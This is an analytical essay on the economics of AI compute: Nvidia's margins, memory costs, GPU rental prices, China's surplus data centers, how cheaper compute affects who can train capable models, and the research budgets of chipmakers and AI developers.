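Lower interest rates would also make compute cheaper. If a state bank accepted a 5% return instead of 10%, the yearly cost of a server that lasts six years would fall by 14%. A government that wants cheap compute can therefore lend to data centers at low rates, without causing a glut in chips.

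### Nvidia's cost and Nvidia's margin

Most of a processor's price is the seller's margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80% on the B200, which implies a price of about $32,000. High-bandwidth memory accounts for $2,900 of the manufacturing cost and packaging for $1,100. The two dies that do the calculations account for less than 15% of that cost.

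The remaining $25,600 covers research and software as well as profit. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia sells most of these processors inside larger systems, probably at lower margins. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 75%, according to Live in the Future's *Semiconductors*.

A fall in foundry prices would hardly affect the price of a B200. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer and that 60% of the dies work. A wafer holds about 65 dies of this size, so about 39 work, and each costs roughly $435. A B200 contains two dies, so if TSMC halved its price and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, a $32,000 B200 would become about $435 cheaper, or 1.4%.

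Competition could lower the price far more. If Nvidia's margin on the chip fell from 80% to 60%, the price would halve to $16,000 with no change in manufacturing cost. Live in the Future counts eight companies that are designing their own chips to avoid Nvidia's margin, and calculates that OpenAI would recover a $500 million design cost in 24 days. That calculation leaves out the years of design work and the wait for foundry capacity. A company that designs its own chips must also buy high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers as Nvidia.

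Memory's share of component costs in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging made up 15% and logic dies 13%. Memory is therefore the only component whose price could noticeably change the cost of compute.

### How much cloud companies spend on memory

In August, TrendForce estimated that memory would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, mainly because of rising prices. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that server DRAM prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise about 270% in 2026, which together would multiply the price by roughly six.

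The 2027 figure is hard to believe. TrendForce also expected total capital spending to grow 50% that year, so if the companies spend $100 in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Spending on processors (apart from their memory), buildings and power equipment would therefore shrink by 9% in the middle of a construction boom. But JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to grow 43% in 2027.

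Two other estimates are much lower. SemiAnalysis put memory at 30% of large cloud companies' spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, as Tom's Hardware reported in April. Deloitte also estimates 30% for 2026 and expects 36% in 2027.

Memory could make up roughly a third of the price of Nvidia's next server rack, which holds 72 Rubin processors. Morgan Stanley estimated that a rack would cost $7.8 million, about a quarter of it for memory, according to Tom's Hardware. That quarter, about $2 million, probably excludes the high-bandwidth memory inside the processors, according to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. The broker Bernstein expects high-bandwidth memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, which would add $1.1 million per rack at 288 gigabytes per processor. Memory would then account for about $3.1 million of the $9.1 million that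 Bernstein estimates for the rack.

Even a company that spent its whole capital budget on such racks would spend only about a third of it on memory. TrendForce's figure of 47% can be right only if cloud companies also buy a lot of memory for ordinary servers and storage, or pay more for memory than these estimates assume.

TrendForce has not updated its forecast that memory will take 68% of cloud companies' capital spending, but its later forecasts undermine that figure. On November 25 it lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for DRAM and NAND to a combined $1,572 billion, ITHome reported. Memory revenue would then grow by 56%, only slightly faster than the 50% growth in capital spending that TrendForce forecast in August. If cloud companies keep buying the same fraction of the world's memory, memory's share of their spending would rise from 47% to about 49%. It would reach 68% only if they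 bought a much larger fraction of the world's memory, leaving less for makers of phones and computers.

### Which price cut would help most

If memory accounts for 47% of capital spending, halving its price would cut that spending by 23.5%. The table compares this with other price cuts, assuming that buyers receive the full saving. The foundry figure uses Bernstein's estimate, from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, that foundries receive 2.5 to 3% of a data center's capital cost. The Nvidia figure combines Epoch AI's $38 billion cost for a data center with the 480,000 processors from the earlier example.

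| Price cut | Fall in capital spending |
|---|---|
| Memory halves, at TrendForce's 47% share | 23.5% |
| Memory halves, at a 30% share | 15% |
| Nvidia's chip margin drops from 80% to 60% | about 20% |
| Foundry prices halve | 1.5% at most |

State money for CXMT and YMTC could therefore more plausibly make compute cheaper than state money for SMIC could. But even if the price of server DRAM halved, it would still be about three times its mid-2025 level, so most of the benefit would be relief from the shortage.

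Buyers might not get the whole saving either. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers responded to the memory shortage by raising prices far more than their costs had risen. They have little reason to cut prices quickly when costs fall. Nvidia could also keep its prices the same and take a larger margin. If sellers passed on half of the 23.5% saving, buyers would save about 12%.

### Why rents leave costs behind

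The number of processors for rent is almost fixed for months at a time, because new ones need servers, buildings and power. When demand jumps, renters bid against each other and the price can rise far above cost, an excess called a scarcity rent. When demand drops, the price can fall toward cash cost, which is only about 21 cents per processor-hour in Epoch AI's model.

The price of renting Nvidia's H100 has both fallen and risen since 2023. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The typical price then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected further declines because newer processors did the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies each month about contracts, some of which it helps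 to arrange.

The price of a chip that Nvidia had sold years earlier rose by almost 40%, although its original cost had not changed. AI agents and image and video generation had increased demand. Expensive memory had also reduced supply by making server prices jump, which led some data center operators to postpone or cancel projects.

Rental prices kept rising for most of the year. By November, the median advertised price for renting an H100 without a long commitment was $3.92 an hour, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Advertised prices vary too much to be a good guide to what large customers pay. For the H200, they ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

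Then the market turned. Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals, found these prices in late November, as reported by SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*:

| Processor | Rent per hour | Fall from peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.87 | 24% | Mid-October |
| B200 | $9.07 | 9% | November 8 |
| H200 | $6.53 | 16% | November 11 |

SpaceX, which trains its own models and rents out processors, cut its price for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid roughly that much, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is now offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

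The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. It reported that rents for Nvidia chips on some multi-year contracts had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which also cites higher financing costs and data center construction delays as reasons for weaker demand. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

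SemiAnalysis measured a smaller decline of 10% in November for B300 and GB300 contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). It attributes the decline to new supply. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts of capacity, and an Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts. About 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented also needs new tenants because of the November rule limiting Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

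The price decline may not extend to the largest training runs. Elon Musk says prices are falling for groups of about 5,000 processors or fewer but rising for some large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). His company rents out processors, so he has a financial interest in these prices, but his claim makes technical sense. Training a large model across thousands of processors requires a fast network between them, so leftover machines spread across several data centers cannot easily replace a tightly connected cluster.

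Rents are still far above cost. A B300 rents for $10.87 an hour, about five times the $2 in the earlier example. A smaller cloud company pays more for its servers and its loans, but even if its costs were twice as high, most of the price would still be scarcity rent. Compute could therefore become much cheaper if the shortage ended, even if chip prices did not fall. Cheaper chips do not help renters much while every data center is full.

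American policy contributed to the November decline by taking compute away from Chinese companies, so developers in China lost part of what American renters gained. Chinese factory subsidies did not cause the decline.

### China's idle data centers

China has already had a surplus of AI processors that did little to help developers. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, local governments, state-owned companies and private investors rushed to build data centers. They announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025). The article cites Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that utilization was about 20 to 30%.

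Many of these data centers were in the wrong place. Investors had chosen remote western provinces for their cheap land and electricity, and those locations suited training. Demand then shifted toward running finished models, and many applications need a data center close enough to users to respond quickly.

Others had unsuitable equipment or inexperienced operators. Some companies came from unrelated industries and had never managed a large cluster. A data center might have a few hundred processors of several different brands, connected by a slow network. Such a cluster can't train a large model, even if many similar ones are idle elsewhere. Some investors were also more interested in government loans, land and subsidized power than in selling compute.

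Idle capacity makes each hour that customers use more expensive to provide. If they use Epoch AI's model data center for only a quarter of the available hours, the full cost per hour used rises from $2 to more than $7.50. The owner cannot charge that much in a glut and has to absorb the loss.

China's glut lowered the price developers paid for good hardware. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from up to 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan, or about $1.80 per processor-hour, by early 2025. This was close to the price of one-year contracts elsewhere, so the glut removed China's scarcity premium without making compute unusually cheap.

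The government later tried to use the surplus. Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with China's three state telecom companies to connect data centers and sell their spare capacity through one network. This is difficult when the machines use both Nvidia and Huawei processors, because software written for one does not run efficiently on the other without changes. By 2026 the country was short of AI processors again, and the output of factories and data centers evidently still did not match what developers needed.

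### Who would get the low price

Trade barriers would keep many developers from buying surplus Chinese processors. The United States doubled its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% in January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. The warning matters more than the tariff, because a company can still save money after paying the tariff if the chip is cheap enough, but few large companies would risk losing access to American technology.

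A glut of Chinese memory can lower prices even for buyers who use no Chinese chips. If CXMT sells more DRAM to Chinese phone makers, Samsung sells them less and has more left for American data centers. Huawei's processors have no such effect on the American market as long as Nvidia can't sell its best processors in China, because Huawei's sales there don't free up Nvidia chips for other customers.

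American tariffs could still cancel part of the benefit. For example, if memory makes up 47% of cloud companies' capital spending, which is TrendForce's figure, a 15% duty on all imported memory would raise that spending by about 7%.

China restricts the market too. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Some had to remove foreign chips they had already installed. Local governments have also cut power bills by up to half for data centers that use domestic chips, according to the Financial Times. Halving the power bill would lower the cost of compute by only 3.5% in Epoch AI's model, though the saving would be larger for Huawei's systems, which use more power.

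A lower hardware bill does not by itself mean cheaper compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares a Chinese data center that spends about $4.2 billion on hardware with an American one that spends $5.6 billion, and finds that the Chinese one gets far fewer machines for its money.

Software is a further barrier, because most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt and retest them for other processors. Suppose this costs $30 million and the other processors are 30% cheaper. A company that spends $1 billion a year on compute would recover the cost in about five weeks, while one that spends $5 million would need twenty years. The developers who most need cheap compute may therefore be the least able to switch. The problem is smaller for those who only want to run a popular open-weight model, because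 someone else has often adapted it already.

Foreign developers could also rent Huawei's processors in China, but the data center that opened for them in November has the computing power of at most about 2,000 H100s. The cluster of H200s that Anthropic gave up is about 25 times as powerful.

### How buyers would respond

Lower prices also lead developers to use more compute. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The table shows what would happen if the price of compute fell by 23.5%:

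| Elasticity | Change in compute bought | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −13% |
| 1 | +31% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +49% | +14% |

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how strongly demand for AI responds to price. SemiAnalysis considers demand relatively inelastic for now because AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost, so customers keep buying when prices rise. That doesn't show how much more they would buy if prices fell. Parekh notes that B200 rental prices rose 48% after late August while Anthropic nearly halved the price of using its models. This is consistent with cheaper AI increasing demand for compute, but three months of data on two prices are not enough to separate that effect from a general shortage.

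An elasticity near 1 is plausible for companies that already spend all the money they can raise. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would start to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If servers cost less, such companies would probably buy more of them. TrendForce expects high prices to make these companies economize on memory, so lower prices might also lead them to put more memory in each server.

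AI developers' demand is also growing so fast that the extra compute from a single price cut would not meet it for long. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year. At that pace, a 31% increase in compute covers about ten weeks of growth. If data centers could not get enough electricity to run the additional servers, renters would soon be bidding against each other again, and the owners of data centers with power would keep the saving on memory as profit.

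## Who could train capable models if compute were cheaper

Cheaper compute makes a given model affordable to more developers, but it also lets the richest developers train better models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both effects with one equation:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Investment is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts those dollars into arithmetic operations, so it improves when hardware gets cheaper. f_a converts operations into performance, and it improves when researchers find better training algorithms. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text.

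### The access effect and the performance effect

If each operation costs *P* dollars, an investment of *i* dollars buys *i* / *P* operations. A model that takes *b* operations to train costs *b* × *P* dollars, so halving *P* halves the training cost. More developers can then afford the same performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer that still spends *i* dollars gets twice as many operations and therefore a better model, which they call the performance effect.

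Suppose a startup spends $2 million on training, a large company spends $200 million, and an hour on a processor costs $2. The startup gets 1 million hours and the company gets 100 million. If the price drops to $1, the startup gets 2 million hours and the company gets 200 million. The company gets a hundred times as much compute at any price they both pay, because it spends a hundred times as much.

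Whether the gap in performance also stays the same depends on f_a. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to compute:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training operations) + *b*

The term *b* rises as algorithms improve. A hundredfold advantage in compute adds 0.168 × ln(100), or about 0.77 points, regardless of the price of compute. If the price halves, the startup and the large company both gain 0.12 points, so the gap between them stays at 0.77.

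The gap can still close on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer gives a large company an advantage on that task. On other tasks, a model is useless until it reaches a minimum level of performance. A chatbot, for example, must be able to write coherent sentences. The developer with the most compute reaches the minimum first and then faces little competition until costs fall further.

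### Price cuts measured in months

Between 2006 and 2021, compute per dollar of AI hardware doubled about every two years. Algorithms have improved much faster. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, or 36-fold in two years.

Pilz and colleagues give a similar, older example. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware improving at its usual pace would explain a fourfold reduction, which leaves a further fiftyfold reduction to be explained by algorithms and other savings.

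A price cut can therefore be expressed as the time that algorithms would take to deliver the same saving:

months = 12 × ln(old price / new price) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, halving compute prices is equivalent to about 4.6 months of algorithmic progress, and cutting them tenfold is equivalent to about 15 months. The largest saving from cheaper memory in the earlier comparison, 23.5%, is equivalent to less than two months.

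The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that used the same methods at different sizes, and they had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama. Two of these imply a yearly gain of four- or fivefold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with threefold in an older study covering 2012 to 2023. The high figures depend heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute for the performance they got. Later models that matched them look extremely efficient by comparison.

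| Yearly efficiency gain | Price falls 23.5% | Price halves | Price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.9 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.8 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16× | 1.2 months | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| 60× | 0.8 months | 2.0 months | 7 months |

Halving prices is equivalent to less than eight months of progress in every row. That figure is even lower for the most capable models, whose developers also buy more compute each year. Their scores rise by about 0.55 points a year, so the 0.12 points gained from a halving equal about two and a half months of progress.

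### Secret methods and cheaper experiments

The conversion into months assumes that every developer can use the latest algorithms, but the leading companies keep many of them secret. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. When the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up its competitors.

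Outsiders may therefore improve more slowly than sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained tiny models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, halving compute prices would help as much as 13 months of such progress. This probably overstates the benefit of cheaper compute, because the experiment used such small models and left out the later stages of training, where much recent progress has occurred.

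Small models also miss some of the benefit of new algorithms. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperforms its predecessor by more as models grow, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the pattern with a hypothetical technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Cheaper compute would let small developers train larger models, which benefit more from such techniques, so these developers would gain somewhat more than the formula implies.

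Cheaper compute could also speed up the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If a price cut doubled the compute available for experiments and the research staff stayed the same, progress would be 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. A sixfold yearly gain in software efficiency would become almost twelvefold. After a year, the faster research would be worth about as much as the price cut itself, because it would have nearly doubled efficiency.

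This figure is only a rough guide because the exponents are assumptions. But the benefit would go mainly to companies that have many researchers and keep their discoveries private, which favors the performance effect over the access effect.

### How much compute recent models used

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

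Vladimir Nesov, replying on LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), writes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more compute. He guesses that training Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations.

Some of the improvement came after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A developer that cannot afford pretraining can apply reinforcement learning to an open-weight model, though that also takes compute.

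These disclosures suggest that compute is less of a barrier than many people believed, and that knowing how to use it is more of one. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a newcomer with the same 10^26 operations would probably get a worse model. But Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### What a training run costs

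An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million processor-hours. That costs about $160 million at the typical one-year contract price of March 2026 ($2.35 an hour) and $270 million at November's median advertised price ($3.92). The table applies the sixfold yearly efficiency gain and keeps rents constant:

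| Performance | Operations | Cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier, at 10^26 operations | 10^26 | $160–270 million |
| The same performance one year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | $27–45 million |
| The same performance two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5–8 million |

A developer one year behind the frontier therefore needs roughly $27–45 million for its final training run. It would need $54–91 million if the yearly gain were threefold, and $10–17 million if it were sixteenfold.

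The most expensive training runs cost more than the first row. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds from Epoch AI's data to July 2026 that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put GPT-4 at $40 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's life that the run used up, so the record would now be around $400 million.

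That is a doubling every year, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth since 2016 that the 2024 study found. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would fall to a two-hundredth in one year if its budget stayed the same while theirs doubled.

### What else newcomers need

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, including failed ones, generating artificial training data, and basic research. At the same ratio, a developer that spent $200 million on a final run would spend $1.8 billion on other research compute.

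Newcomers can avoid some of this expense because they know from the leaders which approaches work. Epoch AI argues that they could replicate a frontier model for a fraction of its original cost. The savings depend on how much the leaders reveal.

Skilled staff are the other large expense. For leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, pay for researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49% of the development cost and hardware made up 47 to 67%, according to Epoch AI. Halving the price of hardware would have cut the total by only 24 to 34%. Newcomers might also have to pay more for staff if cheaper compute led more companies to compete for the same engineers.

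Data may be easier to obtain. The public datasets that Patel and Han used improved greatly between 2019 and 2025, mostly because their creators collected more of the web and filtered it better. The 2019 dataset contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. But the best data for specialized subjects often belongs to hospitals, law firms and other organizations that do not publish it, and cheaper compute would not make it public.

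Newcomers also need many processors in one place with a fast network between them. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months on 5,000 H100s, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. On 25,000 H100s, the run would take less than four months. The recent fall in rents has been clearest for clusters of about 5,000 processors or fewer. Clusters of that size suit a developer one year behind the frontier, who needs a sixth of the compute and could finish on 5,000 H100s in a little over three months.

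### Getting capable models without training them

Most organizations that want a capable model do not need to train one. The simplest alternative is to download an open-weight model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, updated November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A developer that could afford to train only a model one year behind the frontier has little reason to spend $27 million or more if an equally good one is free. Downloading also removes the need for a large cluster, though running the model still takes compute.

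However, the supply of open models depends on decisions by a few large companies. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it introduced in April 2026. OpenAI has moved slightly in the other direction by releasing its gpt-oss models, though it keeps its best ones closed. A model people have already downloaded stays available, but it gradually falls behind if its developer releases no successor. Cheaper compute would matter more in that case, because other developers could afford to train a replacement.

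Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. This saves compute because the new model learns from what the stronger one has already learned. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so a company that distills may catch up faster than the sixfold figure implies. The new model usually remains weaker than the one it learned from. The stronger model's owner can also try to detect and block customers who collect large amounts of output.

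Paid access spreads AI most widely, since customers pay only for what they use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the price of compute. At that rate, the price halves in a little over three months. Even a severe chip glut would speed up this decline only modestly. Customers would also still depend on the developer, who can raise the price, restrict certain uses or withdraw the model.

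Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they adapt it to their own data. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, so modest subsidies can make a difference. Beijing's city government has promised 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year in computing subsidies to companies that provide large-model services, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programs. A year of Beijing's subsidies would pay for only about a third to a half of one final training run at last year's frontier, but it could support a lot of fine-tuning.

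In an economic model by Qian and colleagues, falling compute costs benefit consumers and the company that owns the underlying AI model. The companies that fine-tune it may earn less, because cheaper compute can make them compete harder on quality. Compute subsidies help consumers in this model only when the costs of computing and preparing data are already low. In a separate economic model by Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy for using an AI model can lead its owner to raise the price by more than the subsidy. These results are theoretical and don't come from observed markets, but they show how the owner of a popular AI model could keep part of the benefit of cheap compute.

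### Overcapacity and everyday AI

Chinese overcapacity may do more for the everyday use of AI than for frontier training. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes this case in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (Arab News, first published January 2026). She argues that subsidized factories make cars, drones and robots cheap, so more people buy them. Companies can then train better software on the data these machines collect in real use.

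Electric cars are her main example. More than 60% of those sold in China have driver-assistance features, often at no extra cost. On each assisted trip, the car records what its sensors detect and how the driver reacts. Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total, and domestic manufacturers supply nearly 60% of them. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, recently cut many of its prices in China by more than 20%.

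Cars and appliances mostly use chips made on mature nodes, so a glut of these chips could make those products cheaper even if it did nothing for AI training. Zhang shows that cheap hardware spreads quickly, but she gives less evidence that the resulting data has made Chinese software better than its rivals. Data from driving or farming does little to improve a general-purpose language model, and Zhang acknowledges that China still trails the United States in frontier models. Yang and Zhang (2026) suggest that this lag may matter less than it seems, since the United States could build the best models and still have less influence on how industry uses AI.

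Zhang (2026) does not think all overcapacity is useful. *Democracy vs data centers* treats China's rush to build data centers as a cautionary tale of surplus capacity and canceled projects. A badly equipped data center in the wrong province may be useless, whereas a cheap car still collects data even if its manufacturer loses money on it.

### The likely newcomers

A cut in compute prices lets developers train a model if their budgets lie between the new cost and the old one. If the final training run for a frontier model costs $200 million and compute prices halve, developers who can spend $100–200 million could now train one. For a model one year behind the frontier, the range is about $17–33 million.

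The next table shows how long smaller developers would have to wait for algorithms to bring the $200 million model within their budgets. It assumes a sixfold yearly gain and full access to the latest methods:

| Budget for the final run | At current prices | If prices halve | If prices fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 15 months | 11 months | No wait |
| $2 million | 31 months | 26 months | 15 months |
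| $200,000 | 46 months | 42 months | 31 months |

By the time they got there, the largest developers would have moved further ahead. The waits measure the access effect only.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish between large investors who advance the frontier, "secondary actors" who spend significant sums without trying to lead, and groups with little money, such as academics. Halving the price of compute would mostly help the secondary actors, especially companies that already have a capable research team and their own data but have to ration compute. A university group with $200,000 would still be three and a half years behind, and would do better to adapt an open-weight model.

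More models will cross the 10^26 FLOP mark even without a chip glut. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers could be smaller, because one company can train several such models. The projection relies on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says are typically too high.

Chinese developers are a special case because trade barriers could keep cheap Chinese processors mostly inside China, which would lower the price of compute more for them than for foreign rivals. Suppose compute became half as expensive for a Chinese company and stayed the same price for an American one with 100 times its budget. The American company would then be able to buy 50 times as much compute as the Chinese company, down from 100 times. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the Chinese company would gain 0.12 points on its rival, or about two and a half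 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

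## Research budgets of Western chipmakers and AI developers

A collapse in chip prices would leave chipmakers with less money for research, while AI developers would have more. Some companies belong to both groups. Nvidia sells processors but buys high-bandwidth memory, so it would gain from a memory glut that hurt Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Google designs its own processors and also trains models.

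### What the companies spend

The table shows annual accounts for 2024, the last full year before the memory shortage. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and Nvidia's and Micron's fiscal years differ slightly from the calendar year.

| Company | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 130.5 | 12.9 | 10% | 72.9 |
| TSMC | 90 | 6.4 | 7% | 36.5 |
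| Intel | 53.1 | 16.5 | 31% | −18.8 |
| SK Hynix | 48.5 | 3.6 | 7% | 14.5 |
| Micron | 25.1 | 3.4 | 14% | 0.8 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 350 | 49.3 | 14% | 100.1 |
| Meta | 164.5 | 43.9 | 27% | 62.4 |

Samsung spent about $26 billion on research, but this includes research on phones and appliances. Alphabet's and Meta's budgets also cover much besides AI. Intel's loss had little to do with Chinese subsidies, since its factories had fallen behind TSMC's.

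Nvidia has grown since then. In the quarter to October 2026, it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). For the next quarter, it expects operating expenses of about $11 billion on revenue of $130 billion (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Those expenses include sales and administration, so research will take at most about 8.5% of revenue. Nvidia also paid shareholders $28.1 billion in one quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and it could stop these payments before it had to cut research.

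Young AI developers rely on investors to help fund their research. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025 and took in $4.3 billion in revenue, The Information reported. Some of these investors sell chips. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A collapse in Nvidia's profits could therefore also make it harder for its customers to raise money.

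### Why competition can help or hurt research

Lower profits discourage research because a company has less cash to pay for it and a successful new product earns less. Outside investors can replace the cash, but they have little reason to if the expected earnings have also fallen.

However, competition can also make research more attractive. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, point out that the incentive to innovate depends on the difference between a firm's profit with the new product and its profit without it. Fierce competition may reduce the profit from standing still by more than it reduces the profit from pulling ahead. The table illustrates this with invented yearly profits, in billions of dollars:

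| Firm | Gain from innovating, mild competition | Gain from innovating, fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival, could take the lead | 15 − 10 = 5 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| Behind its rival, could draw level | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Fierce competition doubles a firm's incentive to do research when it is level with its rival, because a lead lets it escape the price war. A firm that is behind has less reason to catch up, because catching up would only bring it into the price war.

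In the model, firms in industries with little competition tend to be evenly matched, so extra competition mostly encourages innovation. Where competition is already intense, more industries have a clear leader and a laggard, and extra competition mostly discourages innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, following an upside-down U.

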